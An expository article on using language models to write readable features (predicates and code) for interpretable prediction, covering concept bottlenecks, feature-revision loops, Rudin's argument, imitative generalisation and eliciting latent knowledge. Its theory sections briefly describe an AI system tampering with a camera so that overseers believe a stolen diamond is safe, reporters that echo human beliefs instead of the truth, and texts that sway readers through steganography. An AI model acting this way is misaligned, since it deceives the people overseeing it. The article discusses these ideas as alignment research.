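# Descriptions and code written by language models as readable features of machine-learned models

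## How a description or a program can serve as a feature

A readable feature is a value that a machine-learned model uses to make a prediction and whose meaning a person can look up in a plain sentence or a few lines of code. Statisticians and programmers used to write such features by hand. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, to write them instead. LLMs also write descriptions of what happens inside other neural networks. Part of the demand comes from law. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) point out in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. A score from an opaque network doesn't provide those reasons on its own.

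### Inputs, features and predictors

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will fall behind on a loan. The input is the applicant's file, which contains payment records, letters and notes of phone calls. A feature is a value computed from that input, such as the number of open accounts, or a 1 if the file mentions a late payment and a 0 if it doesn't. The predictor is the fitted part of the model, which turns feature values into a prediction. It may be a linear model, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results; a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time; or a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees.

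Predictors this simple are easy to read, but they depend heavily on the features they get. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) illustrates the problem with chess. A decision tree that receives only the piece on each of the 64 squares has to test one square at a time, and one square carries almost no information about who is winning. If the tree stops before testing all 64, it may miss a queen. Given the material difference (the weighted count of White's pieces minus that of Black's), the same tree can predict the winner much better than chance with a handful of tests. That number can be computed from the 64 squares, but the tree had no efficient way to do so. When Poesia and Sampaio fitted a random forest to the raw squares of 200,000 positions, its estimates correlated at only 0.306 with those of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine.

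Pixels have a similar defect, since the meaning of one pixel's brightness changes when the object moves slightly. A linear model that counts words must give "late" the same weight in "paid late again", "never late" and "my late husband". Raw inputs can still work well on some data. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, a random forest on raw pixels got 95.6 percent right in Poesia and Sampaio's comparison, against 98.71 percent for a standard image network. They attribute this to the small images and the small training set.

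A neural network avoids the problem by learning its own features. It passes the input through layers of simple units called neurons, and the last layer uses the numbers computed along the way, called activations, as features. Nobody chooses what these numbers stand for, because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Often one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

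One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out on small artificial networks. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third must lean towards one of the others, and reading along the third also picks up some of that neighbour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference. A suitable later layer can suppress most of it as long as few features are active at once, but that doesn't help a person looking at a single neuron. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can also arise without any overlap, when the feature directions don't line up with the neurons.

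### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a name to the obvious alternative of forcing the network to use features that people already understand. In a concept bottleneck, every prediction must pass through a layer of these named features. The paper traces the idea back to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals. In its main example, one network estimates ten clinical quantities from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and a second, much smaller network grades the arthritis from those ten numbers alone. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g turns the x-ray x into concept values and f turns those values into a grade. Since f never receives the x-ray, a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image can correct that one value and get a new grade.

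The constraint had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the best bottlenecks had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck misclassified 19.9 percent and the ordinary network 17.5 percent.

The main obstacle was the labour of choosing the concepts and marking them on the training examples. Radiologists had assessed the clinical quantities in a set of 36,369 x-ray data points, and the bird photographs came with 112 attributes such as wing colour. In a post on statistical models with natural-language parameters, Zhong describes the usual practice as thinking up features, marking each one on every example, and then running a regression. Traditional statistics dealt only with the regression and took the features and their values as given.

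LLMs soon took over the other two jobs. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), a language model wrote the candidate sentences for a bottleneck that classifies images. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), ChatGPT filled in the concept values for film reviews after seeing three human-labelled examples, and proposed concepts of its own, such as "Soundtrack". Using an LLM is far cheaper than paying experts. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) rate the quality of LLM annotations as fairly high, but warn that LLMs hallucinate and contradict themselves. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that earlier methods had no valid way to measure how unreliable a given LLM label was.

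An LLM can write a feature as a natural-language predicate or as a program. A natural-language predicate is a sentence that is true or false of an input, which gives a feature value of 1 or 0. A programmatic feature is a function in ordinary code that takes an input and returns a value. Koh and colleagues distinguished their concepts, which a network learns to recognise, from older feature engineering, in which people write the functions by hand. Programmatic features return to feature engineering, but an LLM writes the functions.

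### Propose, compute, fit, revise

Most of the methods share one loop:

1. A writer model, the LLM that proposes features, receives a description of the task and usually some labelled examples, and writes candidate sentences or functions.
2. For sentences, an evaluator model, an LLM that may be the same one, reads each input and decides whether each predicate holds. For functions, a code interpreter runs them. The result is a table with a row per input and a column per feature.
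3. An ordinary fitting procedure trains the predictor on that table.
4. The errors of the predictor, and often some measure of how much each feature contributed, go back to the writer model, which then proposes again.

Butler and colleagues run the loop with sentences. Their writer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, proposes ten predicates, and the same model, as evaluator, answers all ten for each text in one call. A logistic regression, the standard linear model for classification, then predicts the class from the answers. The writer receives the pairs of classes that the predictor confused, how often each predicate held in each class, and the change in accuracy when each predicate was left out. It keeps the strong predicates and replaces the weak ones. The new set replaces the old one only if it scores better in cross-validation, that is, on portions of the training data held back from the fitting.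 The writer also receives the failed sets so that it doesn't propose them again.

If the language model sees all the data when it writes a concept, no fresh data are left to test that concept. Feng and colleagues therefore try replacing one concept at a time and show the language model only part of the examples, such as half. They then apply a partly random rule to the remaining examples to decide whether the new concept replaces the old one.

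Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, run the loop with code. In each round, their coding LLM sees a sample of at most 100 rows of a data table and writes one Python rule that picks out, or covers, some of the inputs. The surrounding program scores the rule on the whole training set, where every example has a weight. The rule's own weight is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of the positive examples it covers to that of the negative ones, with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. For example, if a rule covers positives with a total weight of 0.3 and negatives with a total weight of 0.1, it gets a weight of about 0.55. The program then multiplies the weight of each covered positive example by 0.58 and that of each covered negative one by 1.73, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. The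 next sample therefore favours examples that the rules so far have failed to explain.

### One credit file in words and in code

An invented example shows how the two forms differ. Suppose that for the bank's loan model one writer proposes the predicate "mentions a late payment" and another proposes this function:

```python
def days_late(payments):
    total = 0
    for p in payments:
        if p.paid is not None and p.paid > p.due:
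            total += (p.paid - p.due).days
    return total
```

The evaluator model has to read each new applicant's file to get a value for the predicate, for as long as the bank uses the model. The function needs an LLM only once, to write it. After that, any computer can run it, and Kumar and colleagues stress the same point about their rules.

The function also gives the same number every time it runs on the same records. An evaluator model is less certain to do so, because its answer may change when somebody rewords the prompt or the provider updates the model. Some files are also ambiguous. If an applicant writes "I have never made a late payment", the letter literally mentions a late payment, and a careful human reader might also hesitate over whether to count it.

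A loan officer who cannot program is better off with the sentence, because she can read it, open the file and dispute a value of 1. Butler and colleagues give this legibility as a reason for preferring sentences to code. The name `days_late` could mislead her, because the function skips every bill without a payment date and gives an applicant who has stopped paying altogether a score of zero. A programmer would probably notice this within a minute and could confirm it by running the function on a made-up record.

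The choice between code and an LLM also depends on the input, since code suits a table of dates while a letter is better handled by an LLM. The prompt that Butler and colleagues give their writer model forbids features that require counting, ratios or subjective judgement. Even so, on a real set of credit reports, all ten of the final predicates contain numerical thresholds, such as "Number Of Satisfactory Trades < 15 (few satisfactory trades)". An LLM makes these comparisons, although one line of code could make each of them exactly.

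Once the values are there, the prediction is arithmetic. Let the bank's model be a logistic regression with two predicates and these fitted numbers:

log-odds of default = −0.5 + 1.2 × (mentions a late payment) − 0.9 × (account older than five years)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For an applicant with a late payment and an old account, the sum is −0.5 + 1.2 − 0.9 = −0.2, which gives a probability of about 0.45. For an applicant with a late payment and a newer account, the sum is 0.7 and the probability is about 0.67. A reader can therefore see that having an old account lowers the first applicant's predicted probability of default from about 0.67 to about 0.45.

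An error in the feature values carries through to the prediction. If the evaluator overlooks the first applicant's late payment, the sum drops to −1.4 and the probability to about 0.20, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the formula. Butler and colleagues warn more generally that a badly calibrated evaluator can corrupt logic that is otherwise transparent.

### Readable by construction, or described afterwards

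The bank's model is readable because the sentences are part of the model itself. Rewording a predicate may change the values the evaluator gives, and therefore the model's predictions.

Other researchers start from a trained neural network, the target model, and describe its parts. A part may be a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An explainer model, also an LLM and sometimes a copy of the target model, writes a phrase or a program to describe when the part is active. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) observe that such descriptions can be vague and inconsistent, and that people may have to relabel them by hand. Zhong notes that the regression described above can also explain a neuron if it predicts whether the neuron responds to a given text or image.

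Still, a description written afterwards plays no part in the computation, so deleting it does not change the target model's behavior, and it can be wrong without any visible effect. An accurate description can also be irrelevant, because, as Shi and colleagues caution, a network does not necessarily use a feature that words describe well. The concept people want may also be hard to find. When Koh and colleagues used a linear model to read bird attributes from an ordinary trained network, they got 9.3 percent of the values wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 percent in networks they had trained with a bottleneck.

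Even when a model is built with named features, those features may not mean what their names say. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined trained bottlenecks and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A feature's value can also carry information about the answer that is not part of the feature's stated meaning, a problem called leakage. And when an LLM judges the predicates, the readable layer depends on another opaque network.

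### Accuracy, truth and use

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness and its simulatability. Faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes, regardless of how plausible it sounds. If a lender's model relies on an applicant's postcode and the refusal letter cites a late payment, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Simulatability is the degree to which a reader can predict a model's output from its description alone. A reader who has the two feature values can work out the bank model's output exactly with a pocket calculator, but one who has only the raw file must also guess how the evaluator will answer. Simulatability also depends on size: one of Poesia and Sampaio's chess models uses up to 50,000 lines of code to compute its features, which nobody could run in their head, however clear each function is.

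A model with readable features can be judged on whether it predicts well, whether its features mean what their descriptions state, and whether a reader can use the features. A good result on one of these is little evidence about the others. Suppose someone relabels the bank's second feature "owns a house" after the evaluator has filled in the values. The model's predictions and accuracy stay the same, but the description is now false and the loan officer will give applicants bad advice.

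Koh and colleagues scored task accuracy and concept accuracy separately, which they could do because people had labelled the concepts. When an LLM invents a feature, no such labels exist, so someone has to collect new judgements. For *Language in a Bottle*, 477 paid annotators rated generated concepts for factual accuracy and other qualities.

Showing that a readable feature is useful requires testing it with readers. Butler and colleagues argue that a credit officer could check every line of their credit model against a report and dispute it. That sounds right for thresholds as concrete as theirs, but they left auditing by domain experts outside the paper's scope.

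## Theoretical arguments for and against readable hypotheses

### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

A lender that has to give reasons for its decisions can either build a readable model or explain an opaque one afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for the readable model wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. An explanation added later is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin reasons that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An applicant who receives an explanation can't tell whether hers is one of those cases.

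Even a close imitation of a model can be unfaithful to how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts consult in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so ProPublica's model could reproduce much of COMPAS's output even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

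Rudin would replace COMPAS with three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, yet the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida. An algorithm found the rules by minimising the share of misclassified people plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule is included only if it lowers that share by at least one percentage point.

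In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts whether borrowers will default, and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models also did as well as black boxes on these data, and one that she helped build won a prize.

Rudin's general argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. A finite set of data can't single out one model, so the Rashomon set may be large. If it is large and varied, it probably contains some functions that simple models approximate well. Her evidence for large sets is that random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform about equally on the same data, although they compute very different functions.

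This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one can be found. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, and she warns that searching them for a simple model can be computationally hard. More data may also shrink the set by ruling out models that fitted a small sample by luck. And a simple model from the set may disagree with the black box about a particular applicant, so it can't explain the black box, although it can replace it.

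The larger gap in Rudin's argument is that she makes her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. When the decision tree for chess saw only the 64 squares of the board, a short tree became useful only after someone supplied the material difference as a feature. Rudin acknowledges that constructing features takes expertise. LLMs now do this work, which brings a new risk that her argument doesn't cover, because a predicate that an LLM evaluates can be clearly worded and still have unreliable values.

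### Searching for a text that explains the data

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), was concerned with a different problem. A network can fit its training data for reasons that no longer hold on new data. In 2020 he proposed a remedy that uses readable hypotheses, called "learning the prior". A prior is how plausible a hypothesis is before anyone looks at the data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

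Barnes imagines people who must sort photographs of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds. They have one labelled set, D, and want to label another, D′. Every husky in D is on snow, while some huskies in D′ are on grass. Two hypotheses fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half contains many white pixels. A person would immediately prefer the first hypothesis, but an ordinary network has no particular reason to prefer it and may misclassify the huskies on grass.

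The proposal puts this preference into the training objective. Let z be a text of labelling instructions, x a photograph and y its label. The search looks for the text

z* = argmax over z of [ log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) ]

where the sum runs over the labelled photographs in D. P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that she gives to the label y when she looks at x and takes z to be true. Since people can't answer this for every text and photograph, models learn to imitate their judgements. People would also find it hard to state such probabilities, so they compare two texts or two labels and pick the more plausible one. As the search moves to new kinds of text, people judge some of those as well and the models train on the new judgements.

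Invented numbers show how the two terms trade off. Suppose D has 100 photographs, and that under either hypothesis a person gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 each time. Both sums are then 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5.1. If she gives the wolf-like dog a prior of one in a thousand and the white pixels one in a million, the totals are about −12.0 and −18.9, so the wolf-like dog scores higher. But the prior is added only once, while the sum grows with the data. If the white pixels gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, their total would still be lower on 100 photographs, at −14.8 against −12.0. On 1,000 photographs it would be higher, at −23.9 against −58.2. Human plausibility can therefore decide between hypotheses that fit the data about equally well, but it can't keep a shortcut from scoring higher if the shortcut fits a large data set even slightly better.

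Once the search has found z*, people read it and label a sample of D′, and a model trained on these labels labels the rest. The model doesn't have to generalise from snow to grass, because its training photographs and the ones it labels later both come from D′. People do that generalising when they apply the instructions to a dog on grass. If weights were fitted to D instead, how the model generalised to grass would depend on which of several equally good solutions training happened to reach.

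The predictions also depend on the instructions. What the search learned from D can affect the new labels only through z, because the models learn to predict human judgements, not correct answers. If someone instead rewarded a network separately for accurate predictions and for a plausible explanation, the explanation would not have to match the computation, which is the defect Rudin finds in explanations added later.

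The loop of proposing and revising predicates resembles this search, but it usually lacks the first term. Butler and colleagues, for instance, accept a new set of predicates when it scores better in cross-validation. In Barnes's example, the held-out part of D would contain the same snowy huskies, so cross-validation could not rule out the hypothesis based on white pixels.

### Texts that are too long or too persuasive

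Barnes presents the idea as a research proposal and doubts that text can hold everything a network learns. It may be harder to describe a breed in words than to teach it with examples, and a text that held all the knowledge of a vision model would be extremely long. It isn't clear what instructions could help a person with a subject such as protein folding. Text is also hard to optimise because it has no gradient, which training uses to find the direction of each small change to a network's weights.

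The objective also rewards a text for seeming plausible, so a search through enough candidates will tend to find texts whose plausibility the judges overrate. Fresh human judgements can correct only the errors that models make in imitating people, so people's own errors remain. The problem gets worse with longer texts, since someone must judge how likely it is that thousands of claims are all true. If models read the text, it might also influence them through patterns that a human reader would miss, which would be a form of steganography.

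The proposed reply is to have other models help the judges. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and delegates them to models. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Either method might let someone use a library-sized z while reading only the relevant passages. But Barnes notes that this requires an aligned model that can read the whole text and pick out the parts that matter. The assistants must already be trustworthy, which is much of what the proposal was supposed to achieve. Filan (2021), who interviewed Barnes about debate, also introduces imitative generalisation as a technique that can in turn strengthen debate.

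Barnes also considers making z a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as a note that neuron 327 indicates dog ears. People would then not need to describe how to recognise an ear pixel by pixel. Keeping the notes true is difficult, because labelling the network's snow detector "husky" does not change how well the annotated network fits D. Barnes hopes that the prior will be low for such a network, because a person should find it implausible that a "husky" signal responds to snow, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. She leaves open whether people could understand a large network well enough to make such judgements.

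### Reporting the facts or reporting what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a vault to describe a problem that may remain even when the assistants are honest and the text is readable. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing among complicated plans, and one of its parts, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show under each plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The picture would look fine, but the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to forecast it correctly. People want to ask whether the diamond is still there, so they train another part, the reporter, on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

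Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in every training case that people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

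The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two possible worlds. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and a hacked camera shows it still in place. The video is identical in both worlds, so the human simulator must give the same answers in both.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into a proof. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. Suppose an evaluator rewards answers according to its best guess, and is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training, it may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes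 in training that a system can learn, every optimal system simulates the evaluator.

The first result shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. It doesn't rule out methods that favour honest systems in some other way, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to give feedback on a model's internal workings. They also assume that the system and its developers reason using the same variables.

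*Eliciting latent knowledge* drops that assumption when it examines imitative generalisation. The search might find a hypothesis that predicts the video very well but contains nothing like "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted it could predict the pixels and still not know whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a method that works in the worst case, and they don't claim that such a hypothesis would be typical.

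The distinction applies to an evaluator model trained on human labels. Suppose the bank uses the predicate "the payslip is genuine" and trains its evaluator on loan officers' answers. An evaluator that detects forgeries would agree with one that predicts officers' beliefs on every payslip the officers judge correctly, but the two would disagree on forgeries good enough to fool an officer. The risk of learning officers' mistakes is much smaller for "mentions a late payment", because a careful reader can check this in the file. Records of who later defaulted provide a check that doesn't depend on human belief, but they reward any value that predicts default, even one that doesn't fit the predicate, and this causes leakage.

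### Readable statements as hidden variables

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its theories would be sparse causal models that connect statements. Some of these statements would be observed, and others would be latent, so the system would have to infer whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's preference for compact theories to favour explanations like those of human science, which users could read.

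In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the statements should be in natural language. Training a model to answer questions about a variable normally requires examples of that variable, which nobody has for unobserved causes. He hopes that if the system learns to express its latent variables in natural language, people can ask about them without such examples.

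Scientist AI's training data have to distinguish factual statements, such as "Smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", from communication acts, according to *The Case for Scientist AI* by LawZero, the nonprofit that develops the system. Hypotheses have the same syntax as factual statements but count as latent, because nobody has observed whether they are true. 80,000 Hours describes the aim as letting a user ask how probable any statement is and learn how confident the model is in its estimate. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* adds a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks its proposals.

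In July 2026, LawZero announced a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. These sources make theoretical arguments for the design, but their passages on readable latent variables do not report measuring whether the system uses the statements in the sense a reader would understand them. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example.

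### Predictions that experiments can test

If Rudin is right, readable models should match opaque ones on tables with meaningful columns. She thinks this is possible for images too, and cites networks that classify a photograph by comparing its parts with parts of training photographs. These were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived them from. Her argument gives less reason to expect good results from simple predictors that receive raw words, pixels or board squares. These may be less accurate at first and catch up as they are given better features. An experiment that finds such features supports her claim for that data set, but a failed search may only mean that the language model writing the features was weak.

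Imitative generalisation predicts an advantage that can't be seen on new data from the training distribution. Testing for it requires a misleading cue, like the snow, that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. The experimenter can then compare a network, sentences chosen for accuracy alone, and sentences chosen for both accuracy and plausibility. The last group should lose the least accuracy when the cue fails. If it loses as much as the others, the judges may have found the cue plausible, or the evaluator may have relied on the cue to answer a sensible question.

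The worry about persuasion can also be tested. If people choose among descriptions by how convincing they sound, the descriptions' ratings should rise faster than readers' ability to predict the model's output on new inputs.

Telling a direct translator from a human simulator is harder, because the experimenter needs questions that people get wrong but whose true answers she knows. She must also show that the model has the relevant information, since it may otherwise answer wrongly only because it lacks it. Friedl and colleagues recommend building models with hidden knowledge for this purpose. In the bank example, she could train a model to recognise a type of forgery that officers miss, fine-tune it on the officers' labels for easier payslips, and then ask it about the forgeries.

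## Prediction experiments with features written in words

A predictor that uses only the answers to a few sentences may be less accurate than one that uses every word of a text or the activations of a neural network. Researchers have measured this loss on news, hospital notes, credit reports and brain scans, but their scores can't be ranked because they mostly used different data and compared against different models. The most general method for fitting such a predictor, from *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), learns the sentences as parameters, just as a regression learns its weights.

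### Sentences as parameters

The basic model has K natural-language predicates and K numerical weights. For a text x, the predicates give K feature values f₁(x) to f_K(x), each 0 or 1. The model multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and gives x a probability proportional to

e^(w₁f₁(x) + … + w_K f_K(x))

The probabilities of all the texts in the data set sum to one. Zhong and colleagues use the example of "is in English" with a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" with a weight of 3. Suppose there are four texts, one for each combination of answers. The English text that isn't about sport has a sum of −5 and a probability of about 0.0003. The English sports text has a sum of −2 and a probability of about 0.006. The non-English text on another subject has a sum of 0 and a probability of about 0.047, and the non-English sports text has a sum of 3 and a probability of about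 0.946. The two sentences and their weights therefore describe a collection that consists mostly of non-English sports writing.

For classification, each class has its own K weights. The model computes a weighted sum for each class, raises e to that sum, and divides the result by the total for all classes to get the probability of the class. The loss is the sum of −ln p over the training examples, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. An example adds 0.11 to the loss if p is 0.9, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. With two classes, this is the same logistic regression as in the bank's loan model.

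Once the sentences are fixed, gradient descent can fit the weights by changing them in small steps. It can't fit the sentences this way, because "mentions a late payment" can't be changed gradually into "mentions a missed payment". Trying sentences at random is also impractical, since the evaluator model has to read every text again for each new candidate.

### Turning a direction into a sentence

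Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by temporarily replacing each predicate with a list of numbers, which they call a continuous relaxation. A neural network first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. The list that replaces a predicate is also a direction in this space, and its value for a text is the dot product of the two lists, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Both lists are vectors of length one, so the value is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The value changes smoothly as the predicate's direction changes, so gradient descent can find a direction that lowers the loss.

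An LLM then puts the direction into words:

1. The program samples texts and sorts them by their dot product with the direction.
2. The writer model reads the sorted list and proposes predicates that explain which kinds of text tend to come later in it.
3. The evaluator model checks each proposal on the texts, and the program keeps the five whose answers correlate best with the dot products.

The program first gives every direction its top candidate predicate, then goes through ten rounds of revision. In each round it finds the predicate whose removal would increase the loss least, fits a new direction in its place while the others stay as sentences, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest loss. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the predicates and Flan-T5, a smaller open model, evaluated them. Both the relaxation and the revision helped on test problems for which Zhong and colleagues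 knew the right predicates.

Converting a direction into a sentence can also make the fit to the data worse, because the direction may combine several subjects that no short sentence covers. Zhong describes a simpler version in which an LLM proposes far more predicates than the model needs, and the model learns during fitting not to use the irrelevant ones.

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) uses text for all of the model's parameters, with no separate numerical weights. People can easily add prior knowledge by writing it down. However, an LLM has to apply the text to each input, so a reader can no longer check the last step with a calculator.

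### Clusters and trends

Features written in words can also describe groups of unlabelled texts. In the clustering model of Zhong and colleagues, each text is assigned to one predicate, and each cluster spreads its probability evenly over all the texts that satisfy its predicate. A text assigned to a predicate that n texts satisfy therefore adds ln n to the loss. Texts that fit no other cluster go into a background cluster that contains the whole collection. If the collection has 2,048 texts, a text in the background cluster adds about 7.6 to the loss, compared with about 5.0 for a text in a cluster of 150. The loss favours predicates that are specific but still cover many texts, because a predicate true of every text doesn't reduce the loss, and one true of a single text reduces it a lot but only for that text.

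They ran this model on 2,048 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. One of the descriptions was "requesting graphic design prompts". A classical topic model, which describes each group by its typical words, gave "ar prompt description detailed" for the same kind of request. They had to read the messages to find out what these words meant.

To find trends, the model gives the predicates new weights at each point in time and adds a penalty to the loss:

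(λ/2) × the sum of squared changes in the weights from one step to the next

A large λ makes the weights change slowly and smoothly over time, while a small one lets them follow every fluctuation. Zhong illustrates the weights with pictures posted on Twitter in 2020, where "contains a medical concept" might have a weight of 5 and "shows athletes competing" a weight of −2. A picture with a medical concept and no athletes is then e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as a picture with neither. On 1,000 real messages to ChatGPT, the time-series model showed a growing share of requests for stories and other creative writing.

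Zhong and colleagues also used the classification model to compare Llama 3 70B with Claude 3 Opus, two LLMs from 2024 with similar overall user ratings. Using three predicates, they found that people preferred Llama's answers when questions were open-ended, but not when they were technical or contained code. The organisers of the rating site had reached the same conclusion by hand. In another run, on what makes pictures memorable, they found that tranquil scenes are less memorable and pictures with emotions and expressions are more memorable. This agreed with earlier research, although the evaluator was given only captions of the pictures.

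Agreement with known results is encouraging, but some of those results may have been in the writer model's training data. The applications also don't show how well the predicates would predict new cases, because the aim was to explain data sets rather than compete on accuracy. Zhong and colleagues report that the many evaluator calls make the method slow and that the predicates are sometimes redundant. Redundancy makes the weights harder to interpret, because if two predicates are true of almost the same texts, the fitting can divide the weight between them in many ways with almost no effect on the predictions.

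### Questions written by a radiologist

A person, rather than the LLM, can write the features. In *CHiLL*, by McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), a radiologist on the team wrote yes-or-no questions about chest x-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?". Flan-T5 answered them, and a logistic regression predicted 12 diagnostic labels from 105 answers. For three tasks based on hospital notes, the questions covered the ten most common diagnosis codes, whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening.

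McInerney and colleagues got better results when they kept the evaluator's uncertainty. They divided the probability that Flan-T5 gave to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" gets 0.3 and "no" gets 0.1, with the rest on other words, the feature value is 0.75. Rounding these values to 0 or 1 lowered the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, by 0.023 to 0.088. Graded values are harder to audit, though, because a doctor can check whether the report describes an enlarged heart but not whether 0.75 is the right number.

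The readable models predicted worse than two less readable ones. One was Clinical BERT, a network trained on medical text. The other was a linear model on 30,000 word counts, weighted by TF-IDF so that words found in most documents count for less. When the linear model could use only 100 word counts, it predicted worse than the readable features on every task. The comparison on x-ray reports also favours models that use words, because a program produced the labels from the reports, which often state them outright.

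When asked directly for the final outcome, Flan-T5 did worse than the linear model on readmission and x-ray reports, about as well at identifying patients' conditions, and slightly better at predicting death. McInerney and colleagues warn against predicting death with a feature such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" It would probably predict well, but it only rephrases the outcome, so a reader would still not know what in the notes had led to the answer.

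The weights gave information about the data as well as the disease. "Apical lucency" is a sign of air around the lung, which can cause part of the lung to collapse, so it should support the label for partial collapse. But the model gave it a negative weight. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find air around the lung often don't go on to look for, or report, the less urgent collapse. In another case, the model predicted fluid in the lung, but the automatic label didn't indicate any. The radiologist looked through the features, reread the report, and decided that the model was right.

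These results are from 2023, and Flan-T5 is weak by current standards. A better evaluator might narrow the gap to Clinical BERT, although 105 questions can still leave out information that a network uses from the full text. While annotating just 50 reports, the radiologist noticed many useful features that were missing from the list.

### Concepts and questions written by an LLM

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) describe text bottleneck models in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. An LLM discovers concepts such as "food quality" and measures them in each text, and a linear layer makes the prediction from these measurements. A concept can have several named values instead of only 0 and 1. After each round of training, the LLM extracts more concepts from the examples with the highest loss.

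*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding* covers 12 data sets, but only small samples of them. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the experiments were limited to 250 texts because each text requires several GPT-4 queries. Later designs try to reduce the number of queries. *ClinStructor* (2025), a method for clinical notes, extracts all its features in one step instead of returning to the hard examples. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to create the concept labels without LLM annotations, and add important concepts to the bottleneck one at a time.

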